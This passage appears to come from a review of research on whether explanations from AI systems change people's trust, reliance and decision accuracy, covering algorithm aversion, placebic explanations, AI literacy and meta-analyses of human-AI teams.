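Dietvorst and colleagues told participants only that thoughtful analysts had built a sophisticated model from past students' data. They did not explain any of the forecasts. Their experiments therefore show a problem that explanations might help with, but do not test whether they would. An explanation could help if the error came from something no forecaster could have known. Suppose the model used a student's test scores and interview to predict that they would do well, and the student then fell ill. Someone who saw those reasons might blame bad luck instead of the model.

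However, an explanation cannot make a model's errors smaller, and it does not show how often a person would have been wrong on the same cases. Even when participants could compare the model's errors with a person's, most bet on the human. People may abandon the model sooner, possibly with good reason, if an explanation shows that an error had a foolish cause.

### A little control over the output

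People may also avoid algorithms because they cannot step in when a case looks unusual. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people thought algorithms weighed information more consistently, but that humans were better at noticing exceptions and learning from mistakes. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) therefore tested whether people would accept a model more readily if they could change its forecasts slightly.

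In the first experiment, 288 people predicted how high-school students had ranked on a maths test, from the 1st to the 99th percentile. They knew that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to take the forecasts as they were or do without them, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles, 76% chose it. Another experiment, with 816 people online, varied the size of the permitted change:

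| Largest change allowed to each forecast | Share who chose the model | Average change made by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.33 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.61 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.00 |

The amount of control hardly mattered, as long as people had some. Those who could make changes also forecast more accurately on average, because more of them used the model. In a further experiment, people who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process, more tolerant of its errors, and more likely to choose the model again after learning how it had performed.

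Dietvorst and colleagues made people more willing to use a model by letting them adjust its forecasts, without explaining how the model reached them. If staff reject a system because they have no say in its output, explaining the output does not remove their objection. A loan officer may understand why the model refused an applicant and still object to being unable to change the decision.

But a little control can make people willing to use a system without letting them oversee it. A change of two percentiles does almost nothing to correct a forecast that is off by 17.5. A bank that let its officers make only tiny changes to risk scores might get them to accept the model but leave them unable to stop a bad loan refusal.

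### Recommendations that people do not understand

Some people avoid algorithms because they do not understand where the advice comes from. *Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compared software with people at predicting which jokes someone would find funny. The software did better than strangers, friends and family, but people were reluctant to rely on it. Yeomans and colleagues think this is partly because people find it hard to understand how the software makes its recommendations.

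An explanation has a better chance here because it addresses the reason for the reluctance. It may not need to be detailed. Shopping and news apps often give a reason in a few words, such as "Similar to this item" or "People who like this also like". Gai and Klesse, in *Making Recommendations More Effective Through Framings*, point out that both phrases can describe the same recommendation. They compared how often people clicked with each phrase in six experiments, two of them inside a real mobile app. In the American Marketing Association's *The Science Behind Recommended for You* (2019), they report that wording based on other users attracted more or fewer clicks depending on the customer and the product.

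These measurements of behaviour are stronger evidence of willingness than a questionnaire. But people risk much less by clicking than by following advice about a loan or a diagnosis. The results also show that the wording of a reason can affect what people do even when it gives them no information about whether the recommendation is good.

### Explanations with nothing in them

A placebic explanation has the form of a reason but contains no useful information, much as a placebo pill contains no drug. The idea comes from an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the request was small, 60% of people agreed without being given a reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone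 who uses a photocopier.

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried the same thing with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten saw no explanations. Ten saw real ones, which mentioned calories, body mass index and how certain the app was. The other ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

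Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten with empty explanations and all ten with real ones. Eight people with empty explanations felt they had understood how the app processed the data, as did six with real ones. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did.

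Groups of ten are too small for firm conclusions, and Eiband and colleagues report no statistical tests. All the participants had a background in IT, so people who know less about AI might react differently. The "empty" explanations also had some content. One promised that the user would get the best result by following the recommendation, because the algorithm had calculated it. That promise may have been enough to persuade people to choose the salad, even without the reason that followed it.

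Poor explanations can also put people off. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (2023), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked participants to judge whether Eurovision songs had won or lost. Those shown an AI's predictions with plausible explanations that did not reflect how it worked were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw no explanation. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (2019), Nourani, Kabir and colleagues found that people underestimated an image-recognition system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Perhaps these results differ from Eiband's because people can compare an explanation of a song or a picture with their own judgement, whereas Eiband's participants had little to check a calorie calculation against.

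Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers compare real explanations with both empty explanations and no explanation. Without the empty explanations, researchers cannot tell whether people responded to an explanation's content or simply to being given a reason.

### Trusting a system and following its advice

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) argue in *Trust and Reliance in XAI* that studies may disagree partly because they measure different things and call them all trust. In one experiment they cite, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and the researchers measured trust as how often participants went along with the AI. Heatmaps and examples increased this. In another, people tried to understand a university admissions algorithm, and the researchers measured trust with a questionnaire. Seeing the algorithm's inner workings improved participants' understanding but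 did not change their trust. In Lee and See's terms, the first result concerns reliance and the second concerns trust, so they do not contradict each other.

Scharowski and colleagues propose questionnaires for trust and behavioural measures for reliance. One such measure is the weight of advice, which records how far somebody moves from a first estimate towards the advice:

**weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)**

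If a loan officer first puts an applicant's risk at 0.30, sees the model's estimate of 0.70 and settles on 0.40, they have moved 0.10 across a gap of 0.40, so the weight they gave the advice is 0.10 / 0.40, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the officer ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. An officer could give the model the highest possible trust rating and still have a weight of 0.25, perhaps because they trust their own judgement more.

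Workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task also affect whether people rely on a system. Scharowski and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. Similarly, most of Dietvorst's participants who were equally confident in the model and the human still bet on the human. In the 2019 experiment on model accuracy, by contrast, explanations did not raise stated trust in the classifier of middling accuracy, but participants went along with it more than with any other system when its explanations were sensible.

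The position paper by Scharowski and colleagues reports no new experiment, so it does not show how large the gap between trust and agreement with the AI usually is. But its argument does mean that researchers cannot use a rise in trust scores as evidence of a rise in agreement, or the reverse.

### Continued use at work

None of these experiments followed employees through months of using a system, so they cannot show whether explanations lead to lasting adoption. Raees and Papangelis classify seven of the 22 experiments in their review as having a business or work setting, but most of the 22 used novices. Actual use can also be a poor measure of willingness because, as Raees and Papangelis note, a person may have to rely on a system they do not trust, for example because their job requires it.

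Older surveys show that professionals have been slow to adopt algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2003 survey of 240 firms in which many did not use forecasting algorithms, although those that did made fewer errors. In a 2007 survey of 149 professional forecasters, many either did not use algorithms or gave them too little weight. These surveys are evidence of reluctance at work, but they don't show whether explanations would overcome it.

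A recent trivia tournament offers some evidence about repeated use, though not from a workplace. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced players who teamed up with AI systems over 24 matches. An AI teammate could answer some questions on its own, and a wrong answer could cost the team points. The human players could mute it for the rest of the game. The AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team kept it active. After one AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ, its team immediately asked to mute it.

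Muting AI teammates was mostly sensible, even though it looks like algorithm aversion. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points per game by muting AI teammates than they would have by leaving them on. Teams more often muted an AI too late than too early. People who abandon an AI after seeing it fail may therefore have good reason to.

In another part of the game, players read the AI's suggestions before giving a final answer. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. However, the features that led players to trust an explanation, such as quotations, differed from those that predicted a correct answer, such as coherent reasoning. The players were volunteers who enjoyed the game and could switch the AI off, so employees who have to use a system every day may respond differently.

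### Should explanations aim to increase trust?

Increasing trust in a system that works well can be worthwhile. In Dietvorst's first experiment, participants would have earned an average bonus of $1.78 by relying on the model and $1.38 by relying on themselves. If a bank has tested its model carefully and found it better than its officers, officers who refuse to use it will make more bad decisions. An explanation that persuades them to use it may do some good, even if they learn little from it.

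But the same explanation might make people just as willing to use a bad model. Atf and Lewis distinguish between "trust enforcement", which means presenting selected information to make people trust a system, and "trust empowerment", which means giving people all the relevant information and letting them decide how much to trust it. By this standard, the app's promise that its salad was best because the algorithm had calculated it is closer to enforcement. A record of how often the app's meal plans had worked and failed would be closer to empowerment. Atf and Lewis counted both kinds of trust in their meta-analysis, so we cannot tell from the correlation of about 0.2 whether explanations helped people judge a system or merely persuaded them to trust it.

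Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, object that much XAI research treats higher trust as the goal and overlooks that explanations can also show people when not to trust an output. When LIME showed that a classifier was relying on the word "Posting" to identify atheists, the right response was to trust the classifier less. A study that measured success by trust scores would have counted that drop in trust as a failure. If people trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, they will follow more of its bad advice.

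Visser and colleagues suggest that trust and distrust may be separate attitudes, not opposite ends of one scale. A loan officer could expect a model to be useful and still watch closely for mistakes, which is roughly what a bank would want. They acknowledge that researchers have done little to test this idea.

People may also need more than explanations of a system's outputs to judge it. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) questions the common assumption that trust follows explanation, and argues that people may need trust precisely because explanation is difficult. A loan officer who cannot follow a model's reasoning can still use the record of past performance that Lee and See recommend. Visser and colleagues report that researchers on human-robot teams also suggest showing examples of a system's failures and describing its limitations to prevent excessive trust.

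One way to test whether explanations help people judge a model or just persuade them to trust it is to provide explanations for both a good model and a bad one. If explanations help people judge, trust in the good model should rise relative to trust in the bad one. The 2019 experiment on model accuracy made nearly this comparison and found that the gap in trust narrowed. Explanations lowered stated trust in the most accurate classifier and did not change it in the worst one, which participants already distrusted.

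## What do explanations do for people who know little about AI?

XAI may have the most to offer people who know little about AI. A new loan officer, for example, may have no idea how the bank's model works. If the model shows reasons beside its risk score, the officer has specific facts to question, as anyone would. A newcomer can also learn from the explanations, for instance by raising the applicant's income and seeing how far the risk score falls. After a few weeks, they might be able to predict which applications the model will refuse and notice when a refusal looks odd, without needing any mathematics or programming.

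Several recent studies found that people who know less about AI are, if anything, more willing to use it. This casts doubt on the common claim that newcomers find AI intimidating and that explanations will make them readier to use it. Explanations may help these users more by giving them a reason to be cautious than by encouraging them.

### What AI literacy is and how researchers measure it

AI literacy is what a person knows about how AI systems work, what they can do and where they fail. The term also appears in EU law. In 2020, Long and Magerko described AI literacy as the competencies people need to evaluate AI, communicate with it and use it in everyday life (cited in Inouzhe Valdes, 2026, *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*). Later reviews divided it into knowledge, use, evaluation and ethics.

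Researchers can measure AI literacy by asking people how much they know or by testing them. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) point out in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* that most existing measures ask people to rate their own knowledge, so they partly capture confidence. A loan officer who uses a chatbot every day may rate their knowledge highly without knowing that the bank's model learned from past loans. Tully and colleagues therefore used tests with right and wrong answers. They wrote one with 25 questions themselves and had the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT produce another with 17.

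A single AI literacy score can hide differences in the skills it combines. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) measured people's understanding of AI ethics separately from their other AI skills. Those who understood the ethics better found AI slightly less acceptable for both personal and professional use. Two people with the same total score might therefore have different attitudes to a new system.

### Are people who know less about AI more reluctant to use it?

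Most people expect those who know more about AI to be more willing to use it. Tully and colleagues asked four groups, including business students and LinkedIn users, whether people who know more about AI would want to use it more or less, and between 64% and 74% of each group answered "more". All 36 senior executives at a European insurer said they would aim new AI products at customers with higher AI literacy.

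In seven studies, Tully and colleagues found that people who knew less about AI tended to be more receptive to it. In a comparison of 27 countries, those with lower AI literacy were more receptive to AI. Undergraduates who knew less about AI were more inclined to use it for their assignments. In an online survey of 401 people, those who scored lower on an AI literacy test reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months.

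Tully and colleagues attribute the greater receptivity to AI among people who know little about it to how they react when a machine does something that seems to require human qualities. They may think that software needs a sense of humour to predict whether a joke is funny, so its success seems magical and inspires awe. People who know that the software matches patterns in data are less amazed. In the studies, people with lower AI literacy rated AI as more magical, and this statistically accounted for their greater receptivity.

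People with lower AI literacy were more worried about AI's impact on humanity than people with higher literacy, and thought it less capable and less ethical, yet they were more receptive to it. An explanation that calms their fears may therefore not remove any obstacle to their using AI.

This pattern depends on the task. It reversed in the last study, where people with higher AI literacy were more receptive when the tasks did not seem to require human qualities. Estimating the risk that a borrower will default seems more like calculation than humour, so the bank officers who know most about AI might be the keenest to use their bank's model, although Tully and colleagues did not test this with bank staff.

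It also depends on the tool. Inouzhe Valdes reanalysed the data from the survey of 401 people, which had averaged answers about five kinds of AI product. These included writing assistants such as ChatGPT, image generators and health apps. The overall result held up, with average use about 0.18 points lower on a five-point scale for each standard deviation of AI literacy. But most of it came from the less familiar tools, as estimates of how many people had never used each kind show:

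| Type of tool | Never used it, low AI literacy | Never used it, high AI literacy |
|---|---|---|
| Writing assistants | 27% | 35% |
| Image, productivity, design and health tools | 50% | 82% |

Here "low" and "high" mean two standard deviations below and above the average. The small difference for writing assistants was not statistically significant in the main analysis, but it was significant when Inouzhe Valdes adjusted for the same characteristics as Tully and colleagues did. The survey seems to show mainly that people who know less about AI are more likely to have tried unusual AI products, which is quite different from relying on one at work.

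An older survey of 1,000 people, *Adopting AI* (2023), found no significant link between knowledge of AI and support for AI-enabled autonomous systems. Experience of using AI mattered much more. Respondents were asked about whole categories of technology. 65% had used AI little or not at all, so the findings may no longer describe the public. But neither this survey nor the later studies suggest that ignorance of AI is the main reason people don't use it.

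Tully and colleagues warn that efforts to demystify AI may reduce its appeal. This would hurt a company selling AI products, but it could help a human-AI team. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) notes that stressing the "magic" of AI may lead consumers to overestimate what it can do. If an officer follows a model out of awe, an explanation that makes the model look ordinary might lower their enthusiasm but improve their judgement of it. The seven studies compared people who already knew different amounts about AI, so they can't show how an explanation would affect any one person.

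### What newcomers see in an explanation

People may also read meaning into an explanation that its designers did not put there. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, compared 96 university students on an AI course with 83 people recruited online who had no knowledge of AI or programming. They sorted participants into the two groups using a knowledge test, self-ratings and a question about past AI classes. The groups were similar in age and level of education.

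Participants imagined that they were stranded on another planet and depended on robots to fetch food across a field of boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots succeeding and failing at this. The robots used the same algorithm and made exactly the same moves, and differed only in how they accounted for them:

- One gave a reason for each move in ordinary language.
- One only announced the move, for example "I will move right."
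- One displayed the numbers it used to choose between moves, without labels. Each number estimated how much future reward a move would bring, but participants did not know this.

Participants then ranked the robots on how understandable, intelligent and friendly each seemed, how confident they felt in it, and whether they would give it a second chance after a failure.

The AI students ranked the robot that gave reasons above the other two on every measure. The people with no AI background found it friendlier than the robot that only announced its moves, but otherwise showed no clear preference between the two. Some of them valued the announcements, even without reasons, because they could check that the robot was working properly by seeing it do what it had said it would do. One wrote that this showed "nothing crazy is going on".

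Both groups read too much into the numbers. The AI students found the robot with numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, yet ranked it more intelligent. Many said the numbers showed that the robot used an algorithm, but so did the other robots. Others believed they could use the numbers to diagnose faults, even though they could not tell what the numbers meant. A few guessed correctly that each number stood for a possible move and that the robot chose the move with the highest number. But even with labels, the numbers would not have shown why the robot rated one move above another.

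Some of the people without an AI background were impressed because the numbers made no sense to them. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent." This is close to the awe that Tully and colleagues describe. But as a group, the people without an AI background ranked the announcing robot above the one with numbers on everything except intelligence, where they had no clear preference among the three.

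The experiment measured impressions, and participants never had to decide whether to rely on a robot. The AI students were still learning, so experienced engineers might have been more careful. Still, the results raise a concern about feature attributions, which often consist of numbers. A newcomer who sees "income: 0.20" beside a loan refusal may take the figure as a sign of rigour without knowing what it measures, and someone who has taken a machine learning course may overestimate how well they understand it.

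### Understanding more without trusting or agreeing more

Explanations can improve newcomers' understanding of a model if they let people experiment with it or put its reasons into words. Cheng and colleagues (2019) tested explanations of a university admissions algorithm and found that understanding rose but trust did not. *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023) cites the study as evidence that people understand a model better when they can change its inputs and watch the output. However, *Mitigating knowledge imbalance in AI-advised decision-making through collaborative user involvement* (Gomez, Unberath and Huang, 2023) lists it among studies in which explanations had no observed benefit for laypeople. These descriptions are consistent if the first refers to understanding and the second to performance and trust.

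Martens and colleagues (2025) found something similar when they used a language model to turn the output of XAI methods into short stories. For the refused loan, a story would put the SHAP shares for income and missed payments into sentences. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports that general users found the stories more convincing than the original explanations in 93% of cases for SHAP and 90% for counterfactuals. It also reports that, in Martens and colleagues' objective tests, users tended to understand the model's reasoning much better with the SHAP stories. But the stories did not change how often users agreed with the AI's decisions.

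This is not necessarily a failure. An officer may understand why a model refused an applicant and still think the refusal wrong, and a person who understands a model better should agree with it more in some cases and less in others. Average agreement could stay the same because these changes cancel out, or because people did not use what they learned about the model.

### Letting people ask questions

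One explanation rarely suits everybody, because newcomers differ in what background knowledge they lack. One person may not know what a heatmap's colours mean, while another may not know that the model learned from examples. Experts who write explanations are poor at guessing what other people know. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested whether people would understand explanations better if they could ask questions about them.

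In one study, 120people from many academic fields, none of whom had taken part in XAI research, saw explanations of three image-recognition networks. The networks were right 84%, 72% and 57% of the time on a standard set of photographs. Half the participants saw LIME explanations and half saw heatmaps from Grad-CAM. For five photographs, all three networks gave the same answer, so participants could judge which was best only from the explanations. If one network relied on a cat's head and body while another relied partly on the background, the first would probably do better on new photographs.

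After a first attempt, half of the participants spent about 15 minutes chatting with what they believed was an AI system. In fact, a human expert in machine learning typed the answers. The others spent 15 minutes reading the explanations by themselves. Both groups then repeated the test:

| Explanation and activity | Correct choices before | Correct choices after |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, with chat | 38% | 53% |
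| LIME, reading alone | 37% | 40% |
| Grad-CAM, with chat | 82% | 92% |
| Grad-CAM, reading alone | 81% | 79% |

For the newcomers in this study, the type of explanation mattered more than the chance to ask about it. Guessing among the three networks would be right 33% of the time, and people who saw LIME explanations without the chat did barely better. People who had the chat with LIME did a good deal better, but they still chose wrongly almost half the time and did much worse than people who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps without the chat.

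The participants asked 397 questions, mostly about basics such as what a deep learning model was, what the colours meant, and how the explanation method worked. Some asked for different explanations, such as why the network had not given another answer. A more detailed heatmap would not have answered any of these questions. Reading alone made people rate the explanations as less useful, perhaps because they spent 15 minutes on something they could not follow.

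People's ratings of their own understanding did not reliably reflect how well they used an explanation. Before the chat, those who saw Grad-CAM chose the right network four times out of five but rated their understanding at only about 4 on a seven-point scale, roughly the same as those who saw LIME. The chat raised self-rated understanding by more than a point in both groups. It also raised trust in the explanation method by almost 0.8 points, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether people trusted the networks more.

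These results probably show what conversation can do under good conditions. The experts understood the methods and answered honestly, and software might do neither. Zhang and colleagues also chose photographs for which the better networks had more sensible explanations. This was a reasonable way to test whether people could read an informative explanation, but it doesn't show that they would notice a misleading one.

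### When a clear explanation supports wrong advice

The explanations that newcomers find easiest to follow may also mislead them most. In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) asked 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists to judge whether eight news items were true. Participants rated each item, saw a rating from a simulated AI system, then rated the item again. The AI was right about six items and wrong about two.

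One version of the system showed only the AI's rating. Another highlighted important claims and emotional language and gave the article's reading level. The third added a short explanation in ordinary prose. People wrote these explanations using sources such as fact-checking websites, so the explanations represent what a very good AI system might produce.

With the AI's help, the crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 73% to 82%, above the AI's own 75%. The journalists' accuracy hardly changed, from 88% to 89%. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that prose explanations brought the crowdworkers close to the journalists' level, because the gap between the two groups was no longer statistically significant in the version with those explanations. But only ten journalists used that version, so the study could have missed even a sizeable gap. The gap was also not quite significant in the version with no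 explanations, which eight journalists used.

Prose explanations also led to over-reliance, especially among the crowdworkers. Both the crowdworkers and the journalists agreed with the AI less when it was wrong than when it was right, so they had some ability to spot its errors. But the journalists agreed with wrong ratings much less often than the crowdworkers did. Crowdworkers who saw explanations trusted the AI more than those who saw only its rating, and found it easier to understand.

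The crowdworkers corrected some of the AI's mistakes. The AI's ratings were right 75% of the time, so even if people followed every correct rating, they must have corrected at least 28% of the wrong ones on average to reach 82% accuracy. This figure combines all three versions, so it doesn't show how many errors people corrected when they saw a prose explanation.

These explanations may have helped for a different reason than XAI researchers usually assume. A summary of what fact-checkers found teaches the reader about the news story but little about how the AI processed it. Crowdworkers lacked the facts about the story, while journalists may already have had them or known how to find them. The summary helps only if it is correct, and a well-written case for a wrong rating would mislead a reader who knew nothing else about the story.

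Marusich and colleagues found a similar pattern with explanations from a language model. They asked 320 members of the public to predict whether students would pass a course or whether people earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw the AI's prediction, and three quarters also saw a prose explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the styles changed accuracy significantly. People followed the AI more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. In an unplanned analysis, agreement with wrong predictions appeared to rise at least as much as agreement with correct ones.

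### Knowledge of AI and knowledge of the task

People who know little about AI may know a lot about the work it helps them with. A loan officer with twenty years of experience may never have heard of a Shapley value, and the data scientist who built the bank's model may never have read an applicant's file. The word "novice" often means different things in different studies. Ehsan and colleagues compared groups that differed in their knowledge of AI, but nobody in either group had experience of guiding robots through lava. Schmitt and colleagues compared groups that differed in their experience of judging news, and chose neither group for its knowledge of AI.

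Knowledge of AI seems to matter more for how attractive people find a system and how they interpret its explanations. Tully's studies link it to how receptive people are to AI, and Ehsan's link it to what people saw in the robots' numbers. It also helps people read a heatmap, and the chats in Zhang's experiment suggest that they can learn some of what they need in 15 minutes.

Knowledge of the task seems to matter more for noticing that a particular recommendation is wrong. The journalists resisted wrong ratings better than the crowdworkers did. Without the AI, they were also more accurate than crowdworkers with similar scores on a media literacy questionnaire, so they probably had practical skills that the questionnaire didn't measure. Gomez and colleagues cite several studies from 2020 and 2021 in which experienced users could tell when to ignore bad advice, even if overriding it took more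 effort.

However, Gomez and colleagues also cite a 2020 experiment in which people who were good at a task still followed incorrect recommendations. None of the experiments described here varied knowledge of AI and knowledge of the task separately, so they can't show how much each contributes or whether people need both.

People without task knowledge have a more basic problem, which is that they cannot tell good advice from bad. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no decisions, and an officer without this knowledge rejects one recommendation in ten at random. The officer will be right 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). An explanation that persuaded the officer to stop rejecting advice would raise accuracy to 80%, but the officer would have learned nothing and would no longer catch any errors. An experiment with novices and an accurate model can therefore make an explanation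 look helpful when it has only made people more willing to accept the model's advice.

Gomez and colleagues asked people in this position to identify uncommon birds from photographs. The researchers chose species whose names gave no clue to their appearance. In some versions, participants described features of the bird for the AI to use in making its suggestion. This made them more willing to agree with the AI and gave them a better opinion of it as a teammate. In Dietvorst's experiments on adjustable forecasts, people were also more willing to accept output they had helped produce. But agreeing more often is only an improvement if the AI is right, and the participants had little knowledge of their own to judge whether it was.

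For some tasks, even experts may lack the knowledge to check an AI's answer. Gomez and colleagues give the example of AI systems that use images of tissue samples to make a diagnosis that usually also requires a molecular test. A pathologist may see which part of the image a heatmap highlights but still be unable to tell whether the diagnosis is correct without the molecular test.

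## Do explanations make the team's decisions better?

People who get AI advice with explanations usually make better decisions than people who get no help, but most of the improvement comes from the advice. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled the results of 33 experiments to compare people who had AI advice with explanations to people who had no AI and to people who had AI advice alone. The second comparison shows what the explanations added.

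Haag gives the results as standardised mean differences, which express the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual scores vary. A difference of about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate. AI advice with explanations raised performance by 0.52 compared with no help (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76, about 4,589 participants) and by 0.09 compared with AI advice alone (0.01 to 0.16, 7,706 participants).

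Suppose loan officers' accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points. Giving them advice with explanations would raise their average accuracy by about five points, while adding explanations to advice they already had would raise it by less than one. A randomly chosen officer who saw explanations would be more accurate than a randomly chosen officer who saw only the advice about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations made no difference. Even so, adding explanations to the advice would help a bank that makes 100,000 loan decisions a year get about 900 more right.

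The true gain may be smaller, because the weaker experiments reported larger benefits. Haag rated 17 experiments as having a low risk of bias, 12 as raising some concerns, and four as having a high risk. In some, the researchers did not explain how they assigned people to groups, and in others they left more than a tenth of the participants out of the analysis. Explanations improved on AI advice alone by 0.28 in the high-risk experiments but by only 0.05 in the low-risk ones, where the confidence interval (−0.04 to 0.14) includes no benefit. In the comparison with no help, the improvement was still 0.62 in the low-risk experiments.

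Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) had earlier concluded, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, that AI with explanations improved people's performance, but that explanations had no effect compared with AI predictions alone. Their analysis included only nine articles. Haag, who included 27, notes that their estimate was similarly small and probably failed to reach significance because there were so few studies.

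Individual experiments have shown the same pattern. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compared people given no AI, an AI prediction, or a prediction with an explanation. Predictions tended to help, but explanations brought no specific improvement.

### How much the results vary

A small average effect could hide experiments in which explanations helped a lot and others in which they did harm. Haag estimates that, in experiments comparing explanations with AI advice alone, half of the variation in results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. If the true effects follow a bell curve, his figures imply that most lie very roughly between −0.3 and 0.5. A bank that added explanations to its software could then see anything from a small loss of accuracy to a moderate gain.

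However, five of the 68 estimates produced most of this spread. When Haag removed them, the average hardly changed, at 0.10, but real differences accounted for only 15% of the remaining variation. Explanations therefore probably made a similar and very small difference in most of the experiments, while a few experiments had clearly better or worse results.

The type of explanation does not seem to account for the differences. The improvement over AI advice alone was 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19) for feature attributions, 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) for example-based explanations, and −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21) for counterfactuals. Only the first result is statistically significant, but the three did not differ significantly from each other, and the intervals for examples and counterfactuals are wide enough to include a benefit as large as that of feature attributions.

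Haag suggests that an explanation helps when its form suits the task. A counterfactual such as "the bank would have approved the loan with an income of £45,000" is more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to change than to an officer who has a minute to judge whether the prediction is right. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not measure how well each explanation suited its task.

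The analysis also covers only some of the possible effects of explanations. Haag included only experiments in which people chose between set answers and saw the explanations while they worked, and measured only accuracy. The results therefore don't reflect any time that explanations save, or anything they teach people that is useful in later cases. Some people in the groups with AI advice alone also saw how confident the AI was. This may have helped them judge the advice, which would make explanations look less useful than they would if compared with predictions alone.

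### When people and the AI are equally accurate

Many early experiments used an AI that was much better than the people it advised. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed eight studies in which explanations appeared to help and found that the AI alone beat the team in every one. In a study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the team 74.6%, and the AI 87.0%. Simply accepting more advice would have raised the team's score, as it would for novices advised by an accurate model.

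Bansal and colleagues therefore ran experiments with 1,626 people in which the AI was about as accurate as they were. They first measured people's accuracy on each task, then selected questions on which the AI had similar accuracy. This left more room for people and the AI to correct each other's mistakes, and following the AI every time was unlikely to be the best strategy.

Two of the tasks were to decide whether a review of a beer or a book was positive or negative. The third used logic questions from the Law School Admission Test, each with four possible answers. The basic version of the system showed the AI's recommendation and how confident it was. Other versions added an explanation, which highlighted influential words in the reviews or gave written reasons for an answer to the logic questions. Bansal and colleagues varied two features of the explanations:

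- Some explained only the AI's preferred answer, and others also explained the runner-up. An adaptive version explained the runner-up only when the AI was unsure.
- Some came from the AI, and others from human experts.

The teams achieved complementary performance in every condition, meaning they did better than either the people or the AI alone. But none of the explanations significantly improved on showing the AI's confidence. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right, but they made people less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects almost cancelled out.

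The explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong advice because they presented evidence for the AI's answer whether or not it was right. For example, a beer review might open with praise and end in disappointment. If the AI calls it positive and highlights the opening, a reader may stop there and miss the ending. In a pilot study with 50 people in each group, highlighting evidence for both answers reduced this problem, but people were less accurate overall than when they saw evidence for only one.

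An explanation can change people's behaviour a lot without changing the team's accuracy. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and an explanation raises the share of its correct advice that people follow by four percentage points. That adds 3.2 points to the team's accuracy (0.8 × 4). If the explanation also lowers error recovery by 16 points, the team loses those 3.2 points (0.2 × 16). A researcher who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that the explanation did nothing, although people were now correcting far fewer of the AI's errors.

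Bansal and colleagues used crowdworkers and tasks that need little training, so their results may not apply to professionals. But the results show that explanations should be expected to improve decisions more than simpler information about the AI's reliability does. For a developer, displaying a confidence score is an easier alternative to XAI, provided that the score is accurate.

### Which partner does better alone

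Later research suggests that explanations matter less than whether the person or the AI is better at the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. On average, a person and an AI together did better than the person alone, by 0.64 on the same scale as Haag's results, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). Neither adding explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

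When the person was better than the AI, the combination beat both of them, by 0.46 over the person. When the AI was better than the person, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a study that used the same design, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same accuracy:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
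| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the bird task, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors to raise accuracy from 73% to 90%. In the hotel task, they overrode more of the AI's correct answers than its wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust their own judgement.

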